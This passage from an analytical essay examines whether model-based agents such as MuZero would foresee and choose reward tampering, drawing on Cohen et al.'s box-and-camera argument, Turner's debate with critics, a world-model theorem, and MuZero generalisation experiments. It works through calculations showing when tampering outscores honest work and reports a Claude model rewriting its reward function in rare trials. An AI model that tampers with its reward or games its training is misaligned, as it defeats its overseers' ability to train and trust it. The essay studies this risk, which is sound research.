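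Psychologists use a similar idea to tell planning from habit. A person who hears that the cheese has moved can go straight to the new place, while a mouse needs a few failed trips to the old one. Gwern described a version for neural networks. One of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewards occasionally swap. A simple network with no memory, trained to pull the left lever, keeps pulling it after a swap until someone retrains it. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and has trained through many swaps, pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without any change to its weights. If it also had an input showing which lever had the reward, it could switch without first pulling the wrong one.

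That last variant is the closest to noticing tampering in advance, since the network acts on a reward it has not yet received. But it learned to use the sign because the sign and the lever that gave reward changed together many times in training. An agent whose reward source has never moved has had no such training. Gwern's example is therefore evidence that an agent can foresee new instances of a familiar kind of change, but much weaker evidence that it can foresee a kind of change that has never affected its reward.

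Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that planning systems generally aim at reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over doing its task. If its task were to eat pizza, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model, but he told gwern that the lesson applies more widely than the essay's analysis.

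Turner accepted that a system optimises reward if most of its optimising power comes from "explicit search on an explicit reward criterion", but he did not count AlphaZero as such a system. Its search usually stops before the game ends, and a trained network evaluates the position reached. Go gives no reward before the end, so when the search stops early, the whole estimate comes from the network. Turner argued that this network may have come to track something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

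Gwern replied that the network is only a cache for the search, and that with enough simulations the search reaches the real ends of games, so the network's errors stop mattering. Gwern pointed to Go and chess programs with this kind of search, which give up pieces or territory when they are ahead because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. A program that valued captured pieces for their own sake would not do that.

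Gwern seems to be right about AlphaZero in the limit, because AlphaZero searches with the actual rules of the game. MuZero searches with a learned model, so a longer search converges on the best plan *in that model*. In the false model of the two-state environment, a search of any length would give a value of 10 for continuing to work and 9 for tampering once. Gwern also relied on the system correcting its errors as it gains experience, but it has no experience of an action it hasn't tried. Turner's worry applies to more of MuZero than of AlphaZero, because MuZero's rewards along the imagined path are learned predictions too. Search can turn a correct generalisation about tampering into a plan, but only if the networks make that generalisation.

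### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a reason why an agent would think of tampering before trying it. They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. A large reward may be meant to tell the agent that the world is in a good state, but the agent may instead conclude that its goal is for the reward to be sent. They find that no observation can refute this conclusion.

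The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents the main example. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which of these future rewards will match by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as reward, rejects the hypothesis that reward matches the number on the box, and from then on maximises the number the camera sees.

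In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out the assumptions that lead an agent to this experiment:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth. If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and only five rewards remain, it doesn't bother to test them.
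- It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
- A cheap experiment exists.

Two further assumptions are that the agent can gain lasting control of its reward and that it would beat humans who tried to stop it. They matter for Cohen's conclusion that such an agent would be catastrophic, but not for whether it would notice the option.

#### Does a value-equivalent learner form hypotheses?

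Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a long series of video games, each one 50 times. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each new game, test the guess, and use what it finds in the remaining plays. He thinks many economically valuable jobs are like this. An agent could presumably manage a narrow task without such reasoning.

A value-equivalent learner starts from the same ambiguity. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, a model that ties reward to the box and a model that ties it to the camera give every executed policy the same value, so both are value equivalent for those policies. Grimm and colleagues' theorems allow more than one model to be value equivalent for the same policies, and Cohen's two hypotheses are a concrete example.

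Cohen's agent handles the ambiguity by giving some weight to both hypotheses, and it recognises that it could find out which is right. MuZero instead trains one set of networks, which produces one prediction for each action. Its loss doesn't require it to find a second explanation of the same rewards or to record how confident it is in the first.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that work keeps the box at 0.5, that the box drops to 0 in any step the agent spends on something else, and that γ is 0.9. Working forever is worth 5. The agent gives weight w to the camera hypothesis and considers holding up a paper marked 1. If the camera hypothesis is true, it can hold the paper there forever, which is worth 10. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses one step and goes back to work, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The experiment is therefore worth

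10w + 4.5 × (1 − w) = 4.5 + 5.5w,

which exceeds 5 once w is above 1/11, or about 9%.

A planner like MuZero could have the same uncertainty, but its search branches on actions and not on their outcomes. If its networks average the two hypotheses, they predict a reward of w for each step with the paper up. Holding the paper up forever is then worth 10w, and holding it up once before returning to work is worth w + 4.5. Neither exceeds 5, the value of continuing to work, until w is above 50%. The planner can't represent the plan "try it, and continue only if it is rewarded", so at a weight of 10% it would reject an option that Cohen's agent would test. Training on many games in which experiments led to more reward might teach the value network to rate experiments highly, but that is an argument about broad training.

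So MuZero's design does not ensure that it meets the assumption about hypotheses or the one about the value of information. A much larger value-equivalent learner might acquire both abilities if its returns depended on them, as they would in Cohen's series of games. But it would have learned to form hypotheses about the sources of reward that varied in its training, and someone would still have to show that it would also form them about the camera.

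#### How strange the camera hypothesis is

Cohen concedes that the assumption about initial bias fails for a chess agent, because "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess games. But an agent that has to understand computers, cameras and infrastructure for its job already has the concepts needed to build the camera hypothesis, so representing that hypothesis adds little complexity.

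This reasoning is weaker for a value-equivalent model. A model that predicts observations has to account for the camera's surroundings in any case, but a value-equivalent model has to include the camera as a separate object only if the camera has affected the returns of some executed policy. The model of a robot whose job is to repair cameras would therefore have to include them, but the model of a robot that merely has a camera might not.

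One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent a sheet of paper during training and signalling that the result didn't count. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis would survive in a slightly longer form, such as "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the cancel button". He conceded that enough such complications might bias an agent against the hypothesis, and said he'd like people to investigate it. The remedy could partly backfire with a value-equivalent model. Before the demonstrations, no return depended on anything in front of the camera. If the demonstrations change the rewards the agent receives, its model has to take the paper into account.

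### Joining two links

A network could most plausibly predict that tampering increases reward, even if the agent has never tampered, by combining two things it has learned separately. Suppose a robot stocks a shop. At each time step its reward is the number on a wall scoreboard, which the shop's computer sets according to how many jobs the robot has done lately. Honest work keeps the number at 5, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 50. The robot also carries a tool that rewrites the electronic price labels on the shelves, and correcting a label counts as a job. It has never pointed the tool at the scoreboard, which works the same way as the labels and can show numbers up to 99.

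A model that has learned that *reward follows the number on the scoreboard* and that *the tool changes what displays show* can combine these facts to predict the result of tampering. Setting the scoreboard to 99 earns nothing for one step and then 99 at every step, which is worth 0 + 0.9 × 990 = 891. A model that hasn't combined them predicts that the robot will earn nothing for one step and then go back to work, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. The planner tampers if it uses the first model and otherwise keeps stocking shelves.

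A value-equivalent model needs particular experiences to acquire either link:

| What the robot has done | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Worked while the scoreboard was accurate | Reward goes with jobs done or with the display; both rules fit |
| Worked while a faulty scoreboard showed the wrong number | Reward goes with the display |
| Rewritten labels that didn't count as jobs | The tool earns nothing; its effect on the labels can drop out |
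| Rewritten labels that counted as jobs | The tool changes shelf labels |

If the scoreboard has never been wrong, a model that ties reward to jobs done and one that ties it to the display both give every executed policy its true value. They still differ by 846 on the untried act. One afternoon with the scoreboard stuck at 8 would distinguish them, because the model based on jobs would predict 5 while the robot received 8.

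The link about the tool has a similar requirement. If no executed policy's return had ever depended on a label's content, the labels would be a superfluous feature in Grimm and colleagues' sense. A network might still encode them by accident, but the loss would do nothing to keep them. Watching the tool at work is therefore not enough for this kind of model, and the robot must at some point have gained or lost reward because of what the tool did.

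Even a robot with all the experiences in the table may not infer that the tool can change the scoreboard. The rule "the tool changes every display except the scoreboard" predicts all its past returns perfectly, and so does the narrower "the tool changes shelf labels". The theorems don't determine whether the network learns one of these rules or the general rule that the tool changes every display, so the outcome depends on how the network stores what it has learned.

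The robot is more likely to learn the general rule if it has used the tool in varied ways. If it has earned reward by resetting shelf labels, a sign on the door and the display on a freezer, a single rule about displays takes less capacity than three separate ones, and it also covers the scoreboard. But if the robot has only ever used the tool on one type of label in one aisle, the narrow rule takes just as little capacity as the general one.

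How the hidden state represents the scoreboard matters at least as much. If it represents the scoreboard as a display with digits on it, a general rule about the tool can apply to that display. But MuZero's hidden state could equally represent the scoreboard as a single quantity, roughly the current rate of reward, which rises when the robot works and falls when it idles. This hidden state would be accurate for everything the robot has done, but would contain no display for the tool to change.

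The policy prior may be less of an obstacle than it seemed, because the network computes it from the hidden state, so it generalises too. If standing in front of the scoreboard produces a hidden state much like the one in front of a wrong label, the network may assign a high prior to using the tool there, and the search will then evaluate that action.

A partial connection would be enough. Suppose the network is so cautious about the new case that it expects the tool to raise the scoreboard only from 5 to 6. Tampering is then worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, which still beats 50. The value network doesn't have to generalise either, if the reward predictor does. A search that looks five steps ahead would count

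99 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ 306

in predicted rewards, so the plan would win even if the value network rated the state at the end of it as worthless. This is a case where gwern's confidence in search seems justified: a few steps of look-ahead can overrule a value network that still reflects the robot's old habits.

The example shows that a value-equivalent model *can* predict the return from tampering before any executed policy has tampered, but not that trained networks often make such connections. *What model does MuZero learn?* found that MuZero's models work poorly for unfamiliar policies, which is some reason to doubt that they do. An agent that began with a network pretrained on text might have both links, but it would have learned them from the text rather than from returns.

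### Noticing tampering and choosing it

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, questions the last step of Kokotajlo's argument, from inferring that tampering would increase reward to doing it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he describes an agent that learns a model of the world, a reward predictor and a value function, and mentions MuZero as a system that has the last two. The agent can observe the rewards it receives but can't query the true reward function about hypothetical cases, so it judges plans by its own learned predictions. Byrnes argues that such an agent generally doesn't try to maximise the reward signal.

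Byrnes's main reason is a principle he calls "Finders Keepers". The learning process changes what the agent values only when a reward differs from the prediction. Once some concept predicts a set of rewards well, there are no errors left to correct. A child learns early that eating candy is rewarding. Years later they learn that certain neural signals accompany the same rewards, but this knowledge alone doesn't make them want the signals, because candy already accounts for the rewards. Byrnes applies this to a robot that people train with a remote-control reward button. Even if the robot understands what the button does, it "might or might not want to" grab it.

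He does think some desire for reward itself could develop, though probably a weak one that competes with others. It would be less likely to develop if the learning process mostly credits whatever came just before the reward, but a bias towards simple sensory cues could encourage it. In the shop, the digits on the scoreboard are a simpler function of the camera image than "jobs done" is, so that bias would favour the rule that leads to tampering.

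Byrnes's agent has a world model that can contain the fact that the button produces reward, separately from whatever scores its plans. A value-equivalent model such as MuZero has no separate store of facts, and the predictions that describe an option also score it. For such a model, correctly predicting the return from tampering is nearly the same as preferring to tamper.

MuZero could distinguish the outcome without predicting the return. Its hidden state might record that the scoreboard now reads 99, while the reward predictor, which learned early to rely on jobs done, still predicts 5. "Finders Keepers" explains how this could happen: as long as the scoreboard has always been accurate, the network can predict every reward from jobs done, so no error pushes it towards the display. The robot would then leave the scoreboard alone because its reward predictor was wrong, and this protection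 would last only until something exposed the error. If the robot ever hit the scoreboard with the tool by accident, it would receive 99 instead of the predicted 5, and training on that step would start to correct the prediction.

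## The case that exploration and broad training would force them in

Tampering with the scoreboard can enter the shop robot's training data or model in three ways. Agents that sometimes act at random will occasionally tamper by chance. Agents that plan may tamper because their models overrate the action for some unrelated reason. A long enough list of tasks might also require an agent to know what its tools do to everything around it, including the scoreboard. How well each of these works depends heavily on what the tampering involves.

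### Tampering by chance

Many learning agents usually take the action they rate highest and otherwise pick one at random. Suppose an agent has four actions and picks at random in 10% of steps, and that a tampering sequence consists entirely of actions it would take only at random. The probability of taking the right action at each step is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the agent needs an average of 40ᵐ visits to the starting state to complete a sequence of m steps.

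| Unusual steps in a row | 10% random actions | Entirely random actions | Ideal bonus for new states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 64 | 120 |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 4,096 | 240 |

If each of MuZero Reanalyze's 200 million frames per game had offered a new attempt, an agent that took 10% of its actions at random would have completed a given three-step sequence about 3,000 times. It would have had only a 5% chance of completing a given six-step sequence even once.

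Usually, though, some of the steps are part of the agent's job. The shop robot already walks past the scoreboard and lifts its tool. If habit supplies four of the six steps, each of those has a probability of 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925, and the average falls to

1 / (0.925⁴ × 0.025²) ≈ 2,200 attempts.

Several routes may also lead to the same result. If a thousand different six-step sequences all change the scoreboard, the average falls from 4.1 billion to 4.1 million. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, an agent pushing diamonds around will probably cross a parameter tile early on. A password of eight random letters is far harder to find by chance, because there are about 209 billion possibilities and getting seven letters right is worth no more than getting none right.

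The last column of the table assumes directed exploration, in which designers give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If every step of the sequence leads somewhere new, and the agent can reliably return to the furthest point it has reached, it needs about 40 attempts per step, or 240 for six steps. This estimate is optimistic, because the agent also gets the bonus for exploring every other unfamiliar path. But even trying every six-step sequence once would take only 4,096 attempts.

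The exploration bonus helps only if the intermediate steps look new, and with a value-equivalent model they may not. If designers measure novelty by comparing hidden states, the agent gets no bonus for moving between two situations that its model has merged because they had the same returns. If they measure it by errors in predicted reward and value, the first five steps of a six-step hack may produce no errors. Measuring novelty on the raw camera image would avoid this problem, but the agent would then need a component that tracks what it observes, which value equivalence was meant to make unnecessary.

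One successful accident may also not be enough. A single surprising step would be one of 25 million in MuZero's Atari buffer. Schrittwieser and colleagues replayed Atari positions more often when the search's estimate differed greatly from the observed return. This would favour a step with a reward of 99 where the model predicted 5. If the scoreboard stayed at 99, every later step would also carry the higher reward. But the model could attribute the jump to the robot's use of the tool, the aisle it was standing in, or the time at which it happened. The buffer also discards old play, so a small gain that the agent never repeated could disappear before the model had learned much from it.

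### Errors that lead to experiments

A planning agent can explore without any random actions, because it acts on its model's mistakes. In the two-state environment, suppose the plan of tampering once and then working is worth 90, but the model values it at 14. That estimate is still high enough that the agent tampers, and its data then include the true consequences. If the model values the plan at 9 instead, the agent keeps working and never observes those consequences.

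Whether an error gets corrected depends on how the estimate compares with the value of the agent's best alternative, which is 10 here. If the model's estimate for tampering is 11, it is 79 too low, but the agent will still try tampering. So the errors most likely to last are those that make an untried option look slightly worse than what the agent already does. A high reward for honest work makes such errors more likely to last, because the estimate for tampering must then be higher before the agent will try it.

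An underestimate of tampering may not be permanent, because the network uses the same parameters for tried and untried actions, so every training update can shift its prediction for tampering. If 300 successive versions each had an independent 1% chance of rating tampering above work, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the versions are not independent, since each inherits most of its errors from the one before. If they all shared one mistaken rule about displays, the probability would stay near 1%.

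Experiments with other actions can also make tampering look worse. Most odd things a shop robot could do with its tool earn nothing. After the robot overrates and tries several of them, its network may learn to expect little from odd uses of the tool, including using it on the scoreboard. Designers sometimes start an agent with high estimates so that it will try everything at least once. This works in a small table of states and actions, where each estimate stays high until the agent tests it, but in a neural network the first low rewards also reduce the estimates for actions the agent hasn't tested.

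In MuZero, the search also has to find an overestimate before the agent can act on it. The network might assign a very high value to the state after Tamper, but if the policy prior for Tamper is tiny, the search may never compute that value. This makes the agent less likely to correct overestimates and doesn't affect underestimates.

Schrittwieser and colleagues partly counteract this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root of the tree during training, as AlphaZero does. A neglected action then gets an occasional visit. If it gets one visit in 50, it has a 2% chance of being played when MuZero samples actions in proportion to their visit counts. But the noise doesn't apply deeper in the tree. If tampering requires two unusual actions in a row, the search may try the first, follow it with an ordinary one, and assign the first a low value. The noise therefore helps more with discovering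 tampering that takes one unusual action than tampering that takes a longer sequence.

### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent that learns many tasks follows many policies, and fewer models are value-equivalent across a larger set of policies. Broad training also makes fewer actions unusual. For example, a robot that only labels shelves has no reason to point its tool at a scoreboard, but one that also repairs signs might.

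The most general result in this area comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Tom Everitt, who led the work on reward tampering, is one of the coauthors. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training. Their goals are sequences of subgoals such as "eventually reach the engineer, then alert them", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that:

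- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy, and for every goal of depth up to n its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

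|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses the agent's choices to work out how often an action succeeds. Suppose a tool changes the scoreboard 35% of the time. The agent achieves its goal if it turns left first and the tool then works at most k times in 20 uses, or if it turns right first and the tool then works more than k times. An optimal agent turns right when k is 6 or less, because the tool will probably work at least 7 times, and left when k is 7 or more. Dividing the switching point, 7, by 20 gives the tool's success rate of 0.35. An agent could not choose correctly for every k without information about how often the tool works.

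With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the largest possible error is about 0.075 for a transition with a probability of 0.5, and about 0.015 for one with a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. For a tampering action that works 99% of the time, an error of 0.015 hardly matters. For one that works 1% of the time, the same error could hide the effect completely, even if the effect is valuable. If working in S1 paid 1,000 per step instead of 10, a 1% chance of getting there would make tampering worth

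0.9 × (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 10) ≈ 99,

almost ten times the value of honest work. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a limited horizon or a nonzero failure rate need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only at goals about the very next state need not have learned any transition probabilities. Adding more one-step tasks therefore doesn't help.

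#### Does the theorem cover the reward process?

The theorem's environment has no reward function, so an agent could satisfy every condition without knowing which states give reward. But the environment can include the physical parts of the reward process, such as the digits on the scoreboard. If it does, a sufficiently competent agent has to know how its tool changes those digits, and so can distinguish the outcome of tampering. To predict the return, the agent must also know that reward depends on the digits, and the theorem doesn't cover that knowledge. If the state description leaves out the scoreboard, the theorem doesn't show that the agent knows anything about it.

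The choice of goals matters even more. The proof recovers the tool's effect on the scoreboard by using goals about that effect, such as changing the scoreboard at most 7 times in 20 uses. A robot that can reliably achieve these goals has either practised tampering or generalised to it from something else. Competence at ten thousand goals about shelves doesn't meet the proof's condition. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient. They may be right, but their theorem doesn't show that a set unrelated to the scoreboard would be.

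In their experiment, they generated environments with 20 states and five actions, trained agents on data from a random policy, and recovered a model from each agent's choices. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. This suggests the conclusion doesn't depend on meeting the competence condition exactly. But a random policy tries every action, so the experiment also doesn't show what an agent would know about an action missing from its data.

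Tampering can also violate the assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other. In the two-state environment, the agent can't return from S1 to S0, so the theorem doesn't apply. Adding an action that restores the old setting would fix this. Changes to the agent's own hardware raise a more basic problem. The theorem treats the agent as a fixed rule that turns histories and goals into actions, and this description doesn't cover actions that rewrite the rule. One could count the hardware as part of the environment, but a robot that erases its memory or switches itself off may be unable to return to its earlier state, which would again violate the assumption.

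*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. One version, which only uses choices between two sequences, also needs far fewer goals.

The extension to partial observability requires that goals refer to the real state of the world, even when the agent can't see it, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. This condition matters for tampering. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world. An agent whose tasks all concern what its camera shows could therefore excel at them without distinguishing a change in the magic box from a piece of paper in front of the lens. Cifuentes adds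 that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly. MuZero faces that kind of time pressure in Atari because it discounts later rewards.

### Does a capable agent have to explore everything?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that real agents won't explore widely enough to find every rewarding act. Theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that some algorithms reach the best policy, but only if the agent keeps trying every action. Under those conditions, the agent would eventually pursue a huge reward, however distant. Turner's example is a person whose learning process would force them to cross the world for cocaine. People aren't like this, and Turner says a real-world AI that tried everything once would soon destroy itself. He concludes that such theorems give no evidence about whether a real-world AI would learn to seize its reward.

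He also considers an agent that presses its reward button by accident early in training, and concedes that this would make the agent more likely to press it again. He suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it does. By then, he expects, the agent will have learned to care about things like putting away trash, and will see that pressing the button would change what it cares about.

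In the discussion under the same essay, Byrnes argued that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head, so designers will presumably build agents that use foresight to decide what to explore. Such an agent could also decline to try an addictive drug. If it had come to value completing its task during early training, when task completion and reward always occurred together, it might avoid situations where one occurred without the other. Byrnes presented this as a possibility and said it is difficult to predict what an agent would end up wanting.

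An agent that avoids the button for this reason has to foresee what the button does. If Turner and Byrnes are right, such an agent would notice tampering before trying it and then decide against it. Their argument is therefore evidence about what agents will do, and it doesn't support the view that an agent's model will leave tampering out. The argument also requires the agent to score plans by something other than predicted reward, which MuZero's search doesn't do.

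Designers who don't want a robot to drop anvils on itself will limit its random actions, which also makes accidental tampering less likely. This half of Turner's argument is more relevant to a value-equivalent learner because it doesn't require the learner to have foresight. However, restricting exploration offers no protection against a model that generalises correctly.

#### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would generally get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete its task, so training would tend to favour the first approach. He didn't think incomplete exploration could prevent this unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of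 an agent that humans reward for its answers. If it can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what will please the human, it constantly encounters the difference between task and reward, without exploring anything unusual.

Finnveden's small discrepancies make a value-equivalent model more likely to track what reward really depends on, though they don't show the model which actions would change the reward process. Byrnes replied that other training pressures, such as a penalty on large parameters, could still favour the simpler rule if the difference in reward was small.

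Cannell raised an objection that applies directly to MuZero. It concerns Turner's example of an agent that avoids a highly rewarded blueberry because it predicts that eating the berry would change its values. Cannell found it bizarre that an agent could predict the effects of its own learning updates without predicting the reward itself, and he bet that EfficientZero would take the blueberry. Turner replied that an agent might care about reward to some extent and still recognise a bad habit, as people recognised vices long before they knew about the brain's reward system. That may describe people well, but EfficientZero has no component that predicts how training will change it. Cannell's bet therefore looks good, provided the network has learned the value of blueberries.

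Daniel Filan, another commenter, pointed out that training in a complicated environment would reward a habit of trying new things in case they are good. An agent with this habit would keep testing options, possibly including tampering. Turner expected bad experiences to refine the habit, so that the agent would only try new things that weren't obviously going to corrupt its values. Who is right presumably depends on how often trying new things was rewarded in training, which the designers control in most training environments.

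Another exchange was about whether training could favour an option the agent had never chosen. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number, considers trying to increase it, and decides not to. He thought training would then push the agent towards deciding to try, since that would lead to more reward. Quintin Pope, a researcher who has worked with Turner, replied that common algorithms aren't that clever, because if the agent never tries the option, the updates contain no information about what would have happened. Oliver Sourbut largely agreed, writing that in simple versions of reinforcement learning, training can reinforce an untried action only as a side effect of generalisation. But he added that exploring enough is about half the point of these algorithms, and that systems with lookahead, including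 MuZero, work differently.

MuZero's search lets it reinforce an action without taking it. If an imagined plan that includes tampering scores well, the search visits it more often, and training raises the policy prior for the plan's first step before the agent has received any reward for it. This avoids Pope's objection only when the model already predicts a good return for the plan.

### What researchers select for

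Even if training doesn't push a single agent towards tampering, researchers might do so through the training methods they choose to develop. In *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, Max H, a writer who has worked in computer security, accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. But Max H adds that researchers try to build systems that maximise reward, discarding algorithms that score badly and developing those that score well on many different tasks. A commenter on Turner's essay found a similar idea in a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who described learning algorithms as competing with one another while developers vary and select them.

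Max H guessed that an agent trained with Dreamer would behave more like a maximiser of its reward function than the agents in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues. A Dreamer agent learns to predict its observations and practises inside the resulting model. The agents in the earlier experiment learned to find cheese in a maze, but many of them kept going to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Max H's reason was that Dreamer's developers were trying to build the best maximiser they could, while Langosco and colleagues only needed an algorithm good enough to produce agents to study.

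If the prediction is correct, better algorithms predict reward more accurately in new mazes, but finding cheese in a new place is still the intended task. Researchers usually compare algorithms on benchmarks where the agent cannot tamper with the score, so noticing opportunities to tamper gives an algorithm no advantage there. Selection could still favour this ability indirectly, because exploring persistently and generalising from little data help with difficult benchmarks and would also help an agent discover ways to tamper.

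Charlie Steiner, another commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposed an experiment that would test this more directly. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid. Later in the episode, an automatic system sets some buttons elsewhere in the grid, and their final pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern gives a reward that reflects how well the agent did the task, and in the other 1% it gives a random reward. The agent could walk over and change the buttons, but the rule that turns patterns into rewards is hard to guess.

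Steiner predicted different results for different algorithms:

| Type of agent | Steiner's prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy trained by gradient descent | Almost never learns to use the buttons if random presses usually lead to very bad rewards; a sizeable fraction do if presses are roughly neutral |
| Model-based agent such as EfficientZero | A sizeable fraction learn to use the buttons even if wrong patterns are very costly |
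| Agent built for exploration, such as DeepMind's Agent57 | Much more successful at exploring the buttons and modelling them |

Steiner thought that much the same design changes that let agents succeed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, would make an agent act as if it were motivated by reward. Turner replied that most of these predictions sounded like ones he would make. But he argued that an agent that didn't find the reward button early would no longer want to press it by the time the agent was capable enough to understand it. Steiner still expected Agent57 or a successor to press the button once it had worked out how.

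Neither reported results. The design would suit a value-equivalent learner well, because the 1% of episodes with random rewards create training pressure for its model to represent the buttons before the agent has touched them. Running the experiment with and without those episodes would show how much noticing the buttons in advance depends on the reward process having varied in training.

Turner agreed that Max H's observation was worth making, but thought the pressure from researchers was probably too weak to produce agents that care about reward. One commenter accepted that a capable agent might be able to hack current training processes, but didn't expect this to happen unless the hack was more or less directly in the agent's path. Max H, drawing on his experience in security, thought cheating would be "very, very possible" for agents at roughly human level. Both could be right, since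 an exploit can be easy for someone looking for it but require an unlikely series of steps from an agent that isn't.

In a later essay about reward hacking in language models, Turner separated tampering with the reward signal from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He argued that almost all the behavior people had observed was the second kind. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic trained a Claude model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks. By his count, the model rewrote its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about more capable models. The low rate also doesn't show whether the model failed to notice the option or noticed it and didn't take it.

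In the same essay, Turner withdraws an argument he made in 2022, that agents wouldn't know about reward early in training, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. He now says he overlooked pretraining, where a language model reads about rewards and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. He thinks a system is more likely to pursue reward directly than he thought in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system spontaneously.

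How long it would take to discover tampering by chance matters much less for an agent that starts from a language model, because the agent can learn about tampering from descriptions in its training text. A value-equivalent learner that starts from scratch has no such descriptions. If one started from a pretrained network and then trained only on returns, its loss would neither favour nor penalise keeping the information about tampering, unless some executed policy's return came to depend on it.

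## How well MuZero's models predict policies they were not trained on

How attractive an untried option looks to a planner depends on what the trained network predicts outside its training data. Researchers can test these predictions by giving a trained MuZero model any sequence of actions, including ones its agent would hardly ever take, and comparing the predicted rewards with the game's actual rewards. *What model does MuZero learn?*, by Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and Frans Oliehoek, reports four experiments of this kind. None of the games lets the agent tamper with its reward, so the results concern unfamiliar behaviour in general.

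### Four experiments on small agents

Jinke He and colleagues used three deterministic games: Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and Breakout, an Atari game.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 30 | 10, or 20 in a later version of the paper |
| Steps the model runs forward in training | 10 | 10 | 5 |
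| Length of the ranked action sequences | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search experiment | 16 | 4 | 32 |

The networks were tiny. The hidden state had 8 numbers and each layer had 16 units in Cart Pole, and 10 numbers and 64 units in Lunar Lander. The first ten Breakout agents trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original MuZero work, and still used more than 400 hours of GPU time.

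To measure error, the researchers picked a state and a sequence of h actions, added up the discounted rewards that the game gave for the sequence, and did the same with the rewards that the model predicted:

error = | Σ γᵏ · real reward(k) − Σ γᵏ · predicted reward(k) |, for k from 0 to h − 1.

This measure leaves out the value network, which normally estimates the reward after the last step, so it would miss any benefit from tampering that arrived later than h steps. The error for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the sequences the policy would produce, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel.

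**The agent's own policy.** MuZero's models predicted the rewards from their own agents' behaviour almost perfectly over short horizons, but the error grew steadily with the horizon, even within the number of steps they had trained on. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. Their predictions also weren't accurate enough for a policy that almost never tampers to determine the value they assign to tampering, which would require a nearly exact fit.

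**Unlikely action sequences.** For each sampled state, the researchers tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two actions to choose from, and of four actions in Lunar Lander, which has four. This gave 256 sequences per state in both games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them and averaged the errors at each rank. The average error increased as the sequences became less likely.

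This is limited evidence about tampering, because an unlikely sequence is not necessarily an untried one. A Cart Pole agent pushes the cart both ways thousands of times, and MuZero's exploration noise and random sampling of actions give even low-ranked sequences some chance of appearing in the data. The errors are probably at least as large for options that no executed policy has taken, but the experiment doesn't isolate those. Also, a well-trained agent mostly avoids sequences because they yield low reward, whereas a tampering sequence could be unlikely and still yield high reward.

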